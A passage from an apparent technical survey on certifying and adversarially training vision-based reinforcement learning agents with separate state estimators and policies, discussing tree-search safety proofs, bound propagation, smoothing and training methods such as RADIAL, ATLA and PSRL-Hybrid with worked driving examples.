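The certification problem is to find the largest ε at which no sequence of perturbations can bring the agent into an unsafe state within a given number of steps, called the horizon.

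The car in the earlier example brakes when its estimated gap is below 20 metres, and its estimate changes by at most 300 metres per unit of pixel change. Suppose the gap shrinks by 5 metres per step when the car keeps its speed and stays constant when it brakes, and any gap below 5 metres is unsafe. The car starts with a gap of 18 metres and takes three steps.

| Budget | Largest shift in the estimate | Gaps the car might reach |
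|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.2 m | 18 |
| 5/255 | 5.9 m | 18, 13 |
| 10/255 | 11.8 m | 18, 13, 8 |
| 11/255 | 12.9 m | 18, 13, 8, 3 |

To cause a violation, the attacker has to keep the car from braking three times in a row, so that the gap shrinks from 18 metres to 13, 8 and then 3. The attacker must raise the estimated gap by 2 metres at the first step, 7 at the second and 12 at the third. With a budget of 10/255, the estimate at the third step can reach only 19.8 metres, so the car brakes. With 11/255, it can reach 20.9 metres, which is enough to prevent braking. The proof therefore holds for 10/255 but not for 11/255, and the exact threshold is 10.2/255.

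### Growing a tree of possible states

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues builds a tree whose root is the starting state. Each node is a true state that the agent might reach, and the algorithm treats each one in the same way:

1. Render the observation for that state, and bound every estimate that a perturbation within the budget could produce.
2. Enclose those estimates in a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each estimated quantity.
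3. Bound the value Q of each action over the whole box.
4. Keep every action that could have the highest value somewhere in the box.
5. Use the simulator to find the state that each of these actions leads to, and add those states to the tree.

Suppose that, over the box, the value of braking lies between 6 and 8, that of keeping speed between 5 and 7, and that of accelerating between 1 and 4. The agent can't choose to accelerate, because the value of accelerating is never above 4 and that of braking is always at least 6. The ranges for braking and keeping speed overlap, so neither action can be ruled out.

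When ε is zero, the tree is a single path, the one the agent follows without an attack. As ε rises, the boxes grow, more actions become possible, and the tree gets new branches. The search ends when a branch reaches an unsafe state, and the agent is safe at every smaller ε.

The proof uses the Q-values only to find which action the agent will choose, so it holds even if they predict reward poorly. The simulator determines whether the resulting state is safe.

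### Bounding the state estimator

Bounding g is usually the hardest step, because g is the large network and its input has the most dimensions. Wu and colleagues allow either of two methods.

One approach is to calculate bounds on the network's outputs. Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, starts with a lower and an upper bound for each pixel and calculates bounds for every neuron, layer by layer. It is fast, but it does not track how neurons depend on one another. For example, if two neurons both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval bound propagation gives a range from −1 to 1. Methods such as CROWN bound each neuron with linear functions of the input, which preserves some of these dependencies.

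Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, compared methods for bounding a controller's behavior, using small image-based controllers they had trained with reinforcement learning. On a braking task over 20 steps, interval bound propagation took 0.13 seconds per set of starting states and left the car's safety margin uncertain by 1.96. A linear method reduced the uncertainty to 0.62 in 1.85 seconds, and the full version of CROWN reduced it to 0.23 in 98 seconds. A tree search repeats the calculation at every node, so a method that takes a minute or more may be too slow even if its bounds are much tighter.

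The other method is median smoothing, which Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed for networks that draw boxes around objects. The agent adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs g on each copy, and uses the median of the estimates. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an ℓ2 length below ε, the median under attack lies between two percentiles of the unattacked estimates:

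Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For ε = σ these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 16% of the noisy estimates are below 17 metres and 84% are below 19.5 metres, the attacker can't move the median outside the range from 17 to 19.5 metres. An average would be worse, because a few extreme estimates can change it a lot, and its bounds are useless unless g has a known minimum and maximum.

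Median smoothing works on a network of any size and needs only the network's outputs. But the agent has to run the network many times per frame. Sampling also only approximates the percentiles, so each bound has a small chance of being wrong. These chances add up over a tree. With 1,000 bounds, each with a 0.001% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1%.

The method also suits ℓ2 budgets much better than ℓ∞ ones. In the earlier example of a 384-by-384 image, changing every pixel by one brightness level gave an ℓ2 length of 1.5. With noise of σ = 0.25, which is already heavy on a scale from 0 to 1, ε/σ is 6 and the lower percentile is about one in a billion, too small to estimate by sampling. Raising σ to 1.5 would bring the percentiles back to 16 and 84, but that much noise would obscure the image.

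### Why the certificate holds

Proposition 2 in the paper by Wu and colleagues states that their algorithm is sound and complete. Soundness means that every budget it certifies is safe. The argument follows the path that the attacked agent takes, step by step.

The path starts at the root, so its first state is in the tree. Suppose the state at some later step is also in the tree. The box for that state contains every estimate the attacker's budget allows, so it contains the agent's estimate. The algorithm therefore kept the action that the policy chooses. The simulator has already followed that action, so the next state is in the tree too. Every state along the path is thus in the tree, and if the tree contains no unsafe state, the agent never reaches one.

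Completeness concerns the opposite mistake, rejecting a safe budget. The search can be complete only relative to the bounds. If the lists of possible actions are exact, the tree contains every path an attacker could cause and no others, so the search returns the true largest budget. Loose bounds add paths that no attacker could cause, and one of these may end the search too early. In the braking example, the budget of 11/255 fails even if no real perturbation moves the estimate by the full 12.9 metres.

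### How much of the tree the search explores

The full tree of all action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, it has about 12 million nodes at 10 steps and 38 billion at 15.

The search visited less than 5% of the nodes in every case Wu and colleagues tested. The share was below 0.01% at horizon 10 and below 0.001% at horizon 15. One would expect this if most states allow only one action under a small perturbation, because the tree would then rarely branch.

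Longer horizons can still require much more computation, even though the share falls. With five actions, those limits would allow up to about 1,200 nodes at horizon 10 and 380,000 at horizon 15. A small tree doesn't necessarily mean the agent is robust, because the search also ends early when a tiny perturbation is enough to cause a crash.

### What the proof assumes

The method needs deterministic dynamics, so that each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. Other drivers must react predictably, and the road's grip can't vary randomly. If an action could lead to several states, the tree would have to include all of them. Observations must also be deterministic, with one image for each state, so weather and lighting have to be part of the state or stay fixed.

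Each certificate requires an exact starting state and covers only that state, so proving the car safe from 18 metres does not prove it safe from 17.9. The algorithm also needs a simulator that can continue from any state in the tree and render the image there. The proof is about the simulated car and applies to a real one only as far as the simulator is accurate.

An advantage of these assumptions is that every node is one exact state, so uncertainty about where the car is doesn't grow with each step the way it does in methods that track whole regions of states. Loose bounds add false branches, but each node is still an exact state.

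The number of actions has to be small because each one needs its own branch, and a policy that sets a steering angle could choose any of infinitely many values. An estimator with memory causes a similar problem, because its next estimate would depend on earlier false estimates as well as on the current image.

Short horizons may be the most serious limit in practice. Fifteen steps last 1.5 seconds for a car that decides ten times a second, and 0.03 seconds for a racing drone like MonoRace that sends 500 commands a second. A car can also reach the end of the horizon without having crashed, but too late to avoid a crash. In the braking example, a two-step horizon would certify every possible budget even if the car were certain to drive on at the third step, because the gap can't shrink below 8 metres in two steps.

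Bounding each stage separately also makes the result looser. Suppose a car brakes when the gap in metres is less than twice its closing speed in metres per second. The true gap is 19 and the true speed is 10. The attacker can only shift both estimates together, from a gap of 17 with a speed of 9 to a gap of 21 with a speed of 11. The estimated gap is always 1 metre below the threshold, so the car always brakes. But the box around these estimates also contains a gap of 21 with a speed of 9, for which the car would not brake, so the algorithm has to add a branch that no attacker can cause.

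The same looseness can arise with the actions. In the earlier example, the value of braking ran from 6 to 8 and that of keeping speed from 5 to 7. Braking might be worth exactly 1 more at every point in the box, in which case the agent would never keep its speed, but separate ranges can't show this. Bounding the difference between the two values would. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces both kinds of looseness by joining the stages, and then several time steps, into one larger network before computing any bounds. The larger network preserves more of the relationships but takes longer to analyse.

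### Certificates for end-to-end policies

Most earlier certificates apply to undivided policies, and they bound either the action or the reward. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both for agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value. They average each Q-value over inputs with random Gaussian noise, which limits how fast it can change. The agent's action then can't change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

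r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averaged Q-values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, r is about 0.026, which is the same as changing one pixel by seven brightness levels. More noise makes the Q-values smoother but also brings them closer together, so raising σ helps only up to a point.

*CROP* also includes a tree search for the total reward, much like the one for safety. The search follows every action that a perturbation might cause and reports the lowest total reward it finds.

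In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) bound an agent's expected total reward over the whole run without using the tree. The agent adds Gaussian noise to every observation. Ordinary smoothing proofs don't cover this case because the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has just added, and an attacker can use that to choose the next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues prove that no such attacker can do more damage than the worst case for an attacker who uses the entire perturbation budget on a single number in the first frame. That worst case is easy to calculate. In their tests on a pole-balancing task and a short version of Pong, the guaranteed reward was higher than what undefended agents earned under actual attacks.

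Their budget B covers the whole run. It limits the square root of the summed squares of all the perturbations, so an attacker who spreads it evenly over 100 frames has only a tenth of B for each frame. In their safety proof, Wu and colleagues give the attacker the full ε at every step.

A guaranteed minimum reward may do little to ensure that an agent is safe. Suppose an agent can earn up to 100 points and loses 10 for a collision. A guaranteed reward of 85 still allows a collision. A much larger penalty helps, but it doesn't rule out collisions if the guarantee is about average reward. With a penalty of 1,000 points, a guaranteed average of 90 still allows a collision in one run out of 100.

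Smoothing could be used for safety more directly, though. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues applies to any yes-or-no property of a run, and "no collision" is one. If the noisy agent avoids collisions in a fraction p of unattacked runs, it does so under attack in at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

of them. With p = 99%, this is 91% when B equals σ and 63% when B is twice σ. The result is a probability, which is weaker than what the tree search gives, but it needs no deterministic dynamics and no short list of actions.

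Research on reward certificates has mostly continued separately. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains smoothed policies for a higher certified return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) replaces the average reward with a measure that also penalises variation between runs. This measure is closer to what a safety engineer wants, but the certificate is still a bound on reward.

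### Verifying image-based controllers

Other researchers have made faster progress on the related problem of proving that a controller is safe from every starting state in a region when nobody alters the pixels. They replace the camera with a renderer, a small network that draws the image for a given state. The verifier can then pass a set of states through the renderer, the controller and the equations of motion, and repeat this for each time step.

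The system closest to a two-part reinforcement learning agent is the emergency-braking car in Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. A perception network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a controller trained with reinforcement learning uses that estimate and the car's true speed to set the brakes. The verifier divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, Cai and colleagues left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. More than half of the proofs relied on working backwards from the unsafe states, because the verifier's forward estimates of which states the car can reach get looser at every step. The whole calculation took 1,043 GPU-hours.

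With colour images and a new renderer, they decided over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed. This renderer takes physical conditions such as lighting as inputs, and these may change at every step, so the proof covers a range of conditions. It does not cover an attacker who changes individual pixels, and nobody has proved how closely the renderer matches a real camera.

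*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap by assuming that every real image lies within a fixed distance of one the renderer can draw, and proving safety for all images within that distance. Adding the attacker's budget to the distance would extend the proof to perturbed images but loosen the bounds. However, the paper tests the assumption by measuring the average error, which does not show that it holds for every image.

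Ma and colleagues also sample the starting states instead of covering them all. If the verifier proves a share v of N random starts safe, then with 95% confidence the chance that a new start is safe is at least

v − √(ln 40 / 2N)

With their 2,000 samples, the subtracted term is about 0.03, so a perfect result would guarantee about 97%. Wu and colleagues could use the same formula to extend their certificates from a single starting state to a distribution of starting states.

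Some recent work concentrates on either perception or control. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes guaranteed limits on a camera's position and orientation from a single image of an object whose shape is known. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the actions of a robot arm trained by imitation can change when the camera moves slightly. Huang and colleagues found it impractical to compute bounds through a large vision network, so they measure how much small camera movements change the network's output and pass only that range through the policy. Their guarantee covers randomly chosen camera positions, so it would not hold against an attacker who picks the worst one.

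Size remains the main obstacle to these proofs. Ma and colleagues used images of only 8 by 16 pixels for their driving tasks. Akinwande and colleagues replaced their original colour perception network, which uses attention and is therefore hard to bound, with a simpler convolutional one. In about 10 GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original. However, the simpler network's distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.17 metres for the original.

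## Training the state estimator and the policy together against attack

Training affects how much can be proved about an agent. If the bounds computed on a network's outputs are loose, a proof of robustness can fail even when no attack would succeed. The right training can tighten those bounds and also make the network harder to fool. In a two-part agent, the state estimator and the policy usually learn from different losses, and each loss leaves out something the agent needs.

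The supervised loss ‖g(o) − s‖² penalises errors in the estimate by their size, regardless of whether they change the action. Suppose a car brakes when its estimated gap is below 20 metres, and the true gap is 18. With estimator A, an attacker can produce any estimate from 17 to 20.5 metres. With estimator B, the range is 15.9 to 19.9. The squared errors at the ends of the range add up to 7.25 for A and 8.02 for B, so A is slightly better by this measure. But an attacker can stop the car from braking only when it uses A, because A's range extends above 20 metres.

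The reinforcement learning loss protects the decision. For an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, it is usually

L_RL = (r + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a))²

where ŝ′ is the estimate at the next step and the maximum is over the next action a′. The loss is small when the predicted value of an action agrees with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state. Nothing in it requires ŝ to be true. An estimator that output 5 metres for every gap below 20 would make the car brake at the right moments. The tree search could still certify this car, since it follows the true state. But engineers could no longer find faults by comparing ŝ with s, or reject an estimate because it jumped by an impossible distance.

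### Protecting only one part

A perfect estimator would never give the policy a false state, so the policy's weaknesses would not matter. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, Gupta and Yang (2018) tried to approach this using a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They kept a ready-made controller fixed and trained a second network, the observer, to correct the measurements before the controller used them. They also trained an attacker to falsify one measurement, the sine of the pole's angle, by up to the equivalent of 0.9, 1.8 or 3.6 degrees.

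Without the observer, the attacker learned to make the pole fall even at the smallest limit. Adding the observer usually kept the controller's score close to the maximum when the limit was small, but the method failed when it was large. The controller had never trained on wrong measurements, so it had no protection against errors that got past the observer.

Gupta and Yang's agent has separate perception and control, although it works from a handful of measurements instead of images, and the training protects only its estimator. The estimator learned from the controller's reward, with no loss term for the accuracy of its estimates. Gupta and Yang point out that it doesn't have to recover the true state, as long as its output leads the controller to the right action.

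Protecting only the policy has a different limit, because a policy can't recover information missing from the estimate. If an attacker can shift the estimated gap by up to 30 metres in either direction, and the car must brake whenever the true gap is below 20 metres, the policy has to brake at every estimate below 50 metres. The attacker can then make the car brake when the true gap is nearly 80 metres. If better perception training cuts the possible shift to 3 metres, the 50 falls to 23 and the 80 to 26.

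A policy can also be vulnerable when it has no approximation error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* shows this with an agent on a small grid that has one target and several traps. The agent's policy is an exact table, but an attacker who may report a neighbouring square instead of the true one can still send the agent into a trap repeatedly. A policy with eight memory states, computed for that particular attacker, gets close to a perfect score.

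The paper concludes that a robust agent needs networks that are hard to fool and a policy that accounts for false observations. It proposes alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which trains an attacker network to lower the agent's reward while the agent stays fixed, then trains the agent against the fixed attacker, and repeats. The table compares ATLA with a smoothness penalty, which discourages the policy from changing its action when the state changes slightly. The scores are for four simulated walking robots under the strongest of six kinds of attack.

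| Robot | Standard training | Smoothness penalty | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

The combination did best on all four robots, though its lead on Walker2d is far too small to be meaningful. (A negative score means the attacker made the robot move backwards.) The comparison is imperfect because the agents trained with only the smoothness penalty had no memory. A stronger penalty could not replace ATLA. On Hopper, the strongest penalty tested cut the score without an attack to 1,436, compared with 3,167 after standard training.

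All of this training was applied to the policy. The robots received their exact state plus the attacker's changes, with no camera or estimator. The two weaknesses also don't correspond neatly to the two parts of a divided agent, since a policy network can be fragile too. But the result is a good reason to doubt that a single remedy applied in one place will be enough.

### Four ways to train the whole agent

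Wu and colleagues compared four training methods on driving agents with a supervised estimator and a Q-network.

The simplest method is to train the whole agent adversarially, using a gradient attack designed to increase the reinforcement learning loss. This treats π(g(o)) as a single network. It has no term that keeps ŝ close to s, and it protects only against perturbations like those the attack finds. Earlier attempts to train Atari agents on attacked frames had little success, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, probably because most of the weakness in such agents lies in the networks. Directly controlling how much a network's output can change has worked better.

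RADIAL (short for "robust adversarial loss") does this with bounds. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, designed it for end-to-end agents. It uses interval bound propagation to find the lowest and highest value that each action could have under any perturbation within the budget. The training loss is a weighted sum

L = κ L_RL + (1 − κ) L_adv

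where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight ordinary performance gets. For an agent that took action a, the adversarial part adds up a penalty for every other action y:

L_adv = Σ_y D(y) · max(0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + ½D(y))

D(y) is the amount by which the unattacked value of a exceeds that of y, or zero if it doesn't. If the two ranges overlap, an attacker might be able to make y look better than a, so the loss pushes the ranges apart. The extra ½D(y) encourages a gap between them as well. Multiplying by D(y) keeps the penalty small for confusing two almost equally good actions.

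In the earlier example, the value ranges are 6 to 8 for braking, 5 to 7 for keeping speed and 1 to 4 for accelerating. If the unattacked values are in the middle of each range, the agent brakes. Keeping speed is worth 1 less than braking, so its penalty is 1 × (7 − 6 + 0.5) = 1.5. Accelerating is worth 4.5 less, so its penalty is 4.5 × (4 − 6 + 2.25) = 1.125. No perturbation can make this agent accelerate, but accelerating is still penalized because its highest value is only 2 below braking's lowest, and the penalty reaches zero at 2.25. Oikarinen and colleagues treat these differences in unattacked value, D(y), as constants when they compute the gradient, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the actions' predicted values more alike.

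In the RADIAL paper's tests on Atari games and simulated robots, RADIAL agents withstood perturbations up to five times larger than agents from earlier methods could. The paper avoids calling the method a certified defence because the bounds computed in training don't guarantee anything about images the agent has not seen.

In a two-part agent, the bounds go from the image through g to the interface, then through the Q-network. RADIAL therefore accounts for how the two parts interact, which a loss on the estimator alone can't do. But like plain adversarial training, RADIAL has no term for the accuracy of the estimate.

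PSRL-AT, the first of the two methods that Wu and colleagues introduced, trains each part on its own interval bounds. (PSRL stands for partially supervised reinforcement learning, and AT for adversarial training.) The loss for the estimator is

‖g_low(o) − s‖² + ‖g_high(o) − s‖²

where g_low(o) and g_high(o) are the lowest and highest estimates that the bounds allow. For a single quantity, write c for the midpoint of the range and h for half its width. The loss then becomes

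(c − h − s)² + (c + h − s)² = 2(c − s)² + 2h²

The loss penalises a range for being off centre and for being wide, and gives both equal weight. If the midpoint is off by 1 metre and the half-width is 2 metres, the loss is 2 + 8 = 10.

This loss also limits the estimation error radius η. In the example, the largest possible error is 1 + 2 = 3 metres, and its square, 9, is below the loss of 10. The same inequality holds for any midpoint and width, and for several quantities added together, so η for an image is never more than the square root of the loss. Reducing this loss therefore lowers a guaranteed limit on the error, whereas training on attacked images only reduces the errors that one attack can produce.

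The weakness of PSRL-AT is that it trains the estimator and the policy separately. The estimator's training doesn't take the braking threshold into account, so it would favour estimator A over estimator B in the earlier example. The policy also has to train on error ranges of about the same size as the estimator's. If the policy learns to tolerate errors of 1 metre but the estimator's range is 3 metres either way, the policy is unprepared for errors between 1 and 3 metres. Training it for errors much larger than the estimator allows makes it needlessly cautious.

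PSRL-Hybrid, the other new method, makes a RADIAL update through both parts and then a second update of g on its bounded supervised loss.

### One training step of the hybrid method

Suppose the training data contain an image taken when the true gap was 18 metres, and the simulator recorded that distance. One step of the hybrid method goes as follows:

1. Put lower and upper limits on every pixel, ε below and above its recorded value.
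2. Push these limits through the estimator. Say that the estimated gap can be anywhere from 16 to 21 metres.
3. Push that range through the Q-network, to get a lowest and a highest value for each action. The range crosses the 20-metre threshold, so the values of braking and keeping speed overlap.
4. Calculate the RADIAL loss, and send its gradient back through the Q-network and then through the estimator. Update both.
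5. Bound the estimator's output again, compare the bounds with the true gap of 18 metres, and update only the estimator.

The update in step 4 can reduce the overlap by narrowing the estimator's range, by changing the Q-network so that braking is clearly better anywhere in the range, or by shifting the whole range down to 12 to 17 metres. The shift guarantees braking but makes the estimate wrong by up to 6 metres. Step 5 discourages this shift because the bounded loss is 4 + 9 = 13 for the original range, 36 + 1 = 37 for the shifted range, and 1 + 1 = 2 for a range from 17 to 19 metres. A narrow range around the true value therefore satisfies both updates.

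The two updates can still conflict when the estimator can't make the range narrow enough. Near the threshold, the RADIAL update may bias the estimate to make the decision safe, and the supervised update may partly undo that bias. With two separate updates, the designer doesn't have to add squared metres to squared units of reward in one loss, but the size and order of the updates still determine which has more influence.

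### The driving experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the four methods in three scenarios from highway-env, a simple driving simulator, with target budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255. Training lasted 40,000 steps. They measured the reward without an attack, the safety they could certify with the tree search, and the error of the state estimates.

The hybrid gave the best balance of the three. PSRL-AT produced the most accurate estimates, which makes sense because only accuracy and tight bounds influence its estimator. Plain adversarial training produced no meaningful certificate.

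The agents given plain adversarial training may have been safe even though they failed, because the looseness of interval bounds compounds from layer to layer. If each of ten layers made the range twice as wide as it should be, the final range would be about a thousand times too wide. RADIAL, PSRL-AT and the hybrid all train the networks to keep these bounds tight. Plain adversarial training doesn't, so it is at a disadvantage when success is measured with them.

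Later work on controllers that receive exact states found the same pattern. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) trained some agents against gradient attacks and others with bounds. Agents trained against an attack performed better under that attack than ordinary agents did, but their provable worst-case performance was no better.

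A fairer comparison of the four methods would also test every agent with a strong white-box attack designed for it. The agent is certainly safe below the budget given by the proof, and certainly unsafe at a budget where an attack succeeds. If these two budgets are close, it hardly matters that the bounds favour some agents. Oikarinen and colleagues propose a test that needs less computation than a full tree search, because it uses a single run in which the agent takes the lowest-valued of its possible actions at every step. But the test relies on bounds to decide which actions are possible, so it would favour the same methods.

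The driving task used much simpler images than a road camera's, and the agent knew its own car's position, so it only had to estimate the rest of the state. In a real car or drone, an error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position would shift its other estimates too. The attack budgets were also small, and interval bounds get looser as the budget grows and the network gets deeper. These results therefore don't show that the hybrid would work on a large perception network facing a visible patch.

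This experiment is still the most direct evidence on the subject, because it combined a supervised estimator, a reinforcement learning policy and a safety rule about the true state. The results support keeping a supervised loss on the estimator during adversarial training. They are much weaker evidence for the exact way the hybrid combines its losses, because other combinations might work as well.

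*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) also trains perception and policy networks together, but its policy learns to move to viewpoints that make recognition easier for the perception network.

### Adding noise inside a driving system

Another way to protect several parts at once is to attack the connections between them during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to UniAD, a driving system, in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*. UniAD has five learned modules that track objects, map the road, predict motion, predict which space will be occupied, and plan a path. The modules learned from recorded driving through supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. They pass learned features to each other, so their interfaces are less strictly defined than a list of positions and speeds.

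The method adds worst-case noise to the camera image and to the input of each later module. It chooses the noise to increase the system's total loss, the sum of the five modules' losses. The researchers also tried choosing each module's noise to increase only that module's loss, and choosing all the noise to increase only the planning loss. Neither protected the planned path as well. This suggests that the losses of the modules before planning are worth keeping even when only the final path matters, which agrees with the driving experiment of Wu and colleagues.

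The method updates the weights on the five losses every 100 batches. It compares each module's latest loss with its previous one and gives more weight to modules whose loss is falling slowly. For example, if three modules now have 80%, 90% and 100% of their previous loss, the formula gives new weights of about 0.19, 0.64 and 2.17, which are then averaged with the old weights. This avoids setting the balance by hand. However, because the formula divides by the spread of the three ratios, ratios of 99.8%, 99.9% and 100% would give the same new weights. Late in training, the weights may therefore mostly follow random variation.

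The table shows UniAD's average error in metres for the path it plans over the next three seconds. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Training | No attack | Multi-step ℓ∞ attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| Adversarial training on images only (four versions) | 1.38 to 1.46 | 1.99 to 2.28 | 2.15 to 2.68 |
| Module-wise | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |

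Module-wise training did better than image-only training against the strong attacks, and it reduced accuracy less when there was no attack. But it did worse against a one-step attack, with an error of 1.62 metres compared with 1.30 to 1.47.

Results for a second system, VAD, are less convincing. The defence reduced its error under AutoAttack only from 1.35 to 1.24 metres, and raised its error without an attack from 0.73 to 1.08 metres. The defended VAD also had a smaller error under the multi-step attack (0.89 metres) than with no attack. An attack should increase the error, so either this one was badly matched to the system or the figures come from different conditions.

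Zhang and colleagues trained UniAD with noise at only one of the five points, and then with noise at all but one. The connection from tracking to motion prediction mattered most in both tests. This is the most interesting result for a two-part agent, because that connection is roughly where perception passes its output to the rest of the system, like the interface between g and π. They repeated each setting 20 times, so this finding is more reliable than most in the area.

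An attacker with access only to the camera can't choose the noise in the signals between modules independently of the noise in the image. Module-wise training therefore prepares the later modules for combinations of noise that may never occur, which could reduce accuracy unnecessarily. It might help against an attacker who can make limited changes to those signals directly, but not against one who can replace them entirely.

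One pass through the training data took a day on eight large graphics processors, so the researchers fine-tuned an already trained model for three passes. Most of their measurements use recorded driving, though they also report better resilience in closed-loop simulation. Module-wise training protects every learned part of a divided driving system, but it would have to be adapted for an agent that learns from reward.

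### Training the policy against false states

ATLA alternates between training an attacker and training the policy against it. The attacker trains on a frozen copy of the agent, so it becomes slightly out of date as the agent resumes training and changes. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) identifies this problem and proposes a "virtual" form of the alternation to reduce it. That method also protects only the policy.

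The attacker's goal during training also matters. ATLA's attacker learns to lower the agent's reward, but *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (Liu et al., 2022) found that an attacker who tries to raise the reward can be dangerous in tasks with a separate safety limit. For example, a car might earn more reward by driving faster, and an attacker who hides the vehicles ahead would encourage it to do so. This attack is also hard to notice because the reward stays high. An agent trained only against reward-lowering attacks could be poorly prepared for it, so the training attacker for a driving agent with a rule about collisions should aim directly at unsafe states.

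Set-based training needs no attacker. Wendl and colleagues represent all the states that an attacker could report as one set, and pass the whole set through the policy. The basic loss for a single output is

½(c − y)² + w ln(d)

Here c is the centre of the output set, d its width, y the target and w a weight. Like the estimator loss in PSRL-AT, this loss has one term for the error of the centre and one for the width. PSRL-AT squares the width, so the gradient that narrows the set shrinks as the set gets smaller. This loss uses the logarithm of the width instead, so halving the width always lowers that term by the same amount.

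The researchers could verify these agents for perturbations up to nine times larger than they could for agents trained with the other methods. Verification was also faster. On one navigation task, the time fell from 423 seconds to 2 with the researchers' own software. Two other verification programs that had failed on the standard agent succeeded on this one. The faster version of the method took less than twice as long to train as a standard agent, and the more thorough version took four to five times as long.

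The sets are zonotopes, each defined by a centre and a list of directions in which the state can move. They could be useful between the two parts of an agent because they record how errors move together. In the earlier example, an attacker could shift the estimated gap and speed only along a line from (17 m, 9 m/s) to (21 m, 11 m/s). A zonotope with centre (19, 10) and the single direction (2, 1) describes that line exactly, which a box can't do.

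Set-based training has protected only small policies that take exact states as input, and it has not been tried on an agent with separate perception and control. Starting from an image would be hard because each pixel adds a direction to the set. A 384 by 384 image would start with 147,456 directions, and memory was already a problem for networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. A designer might use interval bounds for most of the estimator and zonotopes only from the interface onward, but the intervals would already have lost the relationships inside g.

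### Choosing cautiously instead of training differently

The belief-enriched method mentioned earlier keeps a set M of true states that fit everything the agent has observed. It uses a pessimistic rule, which chooses the action whose worst value over that set is highest:

action = arg max over a of [min over m in M of Q(m, a)]

The method applies this caution both when it trains the Q-function and when the agent acts. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested the two uses separately. They trained one Q-function with the pessimistic update and another with the ordinary update on data collected under attack. They then ran each with the pessimistic rule and with the ordinary rule, which picks the action that looks best for the reported state.

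Most of the protection came from the rule agents used to choose actions. On a five-by-five grid, with 500 independently trained agents of each kind, switching to the pessimistic rule improved the worst result for 90% of agents with the pessimistic Q-function and 76% of agents with the other Q-function. Agents that trained on attacked data but used the ordinary rule did about as well under attack as agents with standard training. In a pole-balancing task, an unmodified Q-function scored the maximum of 500 with the pessimistic rule, both under random noise and under an attack that searched for harmful perturbations, but averaged about 300 with the ordinary rule.

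Adding attacked examples to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a robust policy, but this result covers only one family of methods in three small tasks. ATLA also trains on attacked states and improves robustness, although its agents learn a policy directly instead of acting on Q-values.

Pessimism also has drawbacks. On the small grid, pessimistic agents often wandered until the time limit even when nobody was attacking, because the set of possible states rarely narrowed to a single square. In the pole-balancing task, each decision took 34 times as long, and the agent needed an exact model of the dynamics to keep track of the possible states.

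Venkatesh and colleagues gave their agents the state directly, so this again protects only the policy. In a two-part agent, the set of possible states would depend on the estimation error radius η. If the estimated gap is 22 metres and η is 3.5 metres, the true gap could be as small as 18.5 metres, and a cautious car that must brake below 20 metres has to brake. If η is 1.2 metres, the true gap is at least 20.8 metres, and the car can keep its speed. Training the estimator to reduce η would therefore let the policy be less cautious without making it less safe, provided that the estimation error stays within η for the images the car actually receives.

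## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Reducing the estimation error radius η can lower ordinary accuracy. One way to make an estimator harder to mislead is to have it rely less on its sensor, but this usually makes its estimates less accurate when the sensor is working properly.

### A filter with one number to adjust

Suppose a program tracks a distance with a linear filter, which works much like the Luenberger observer described earlier:

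new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

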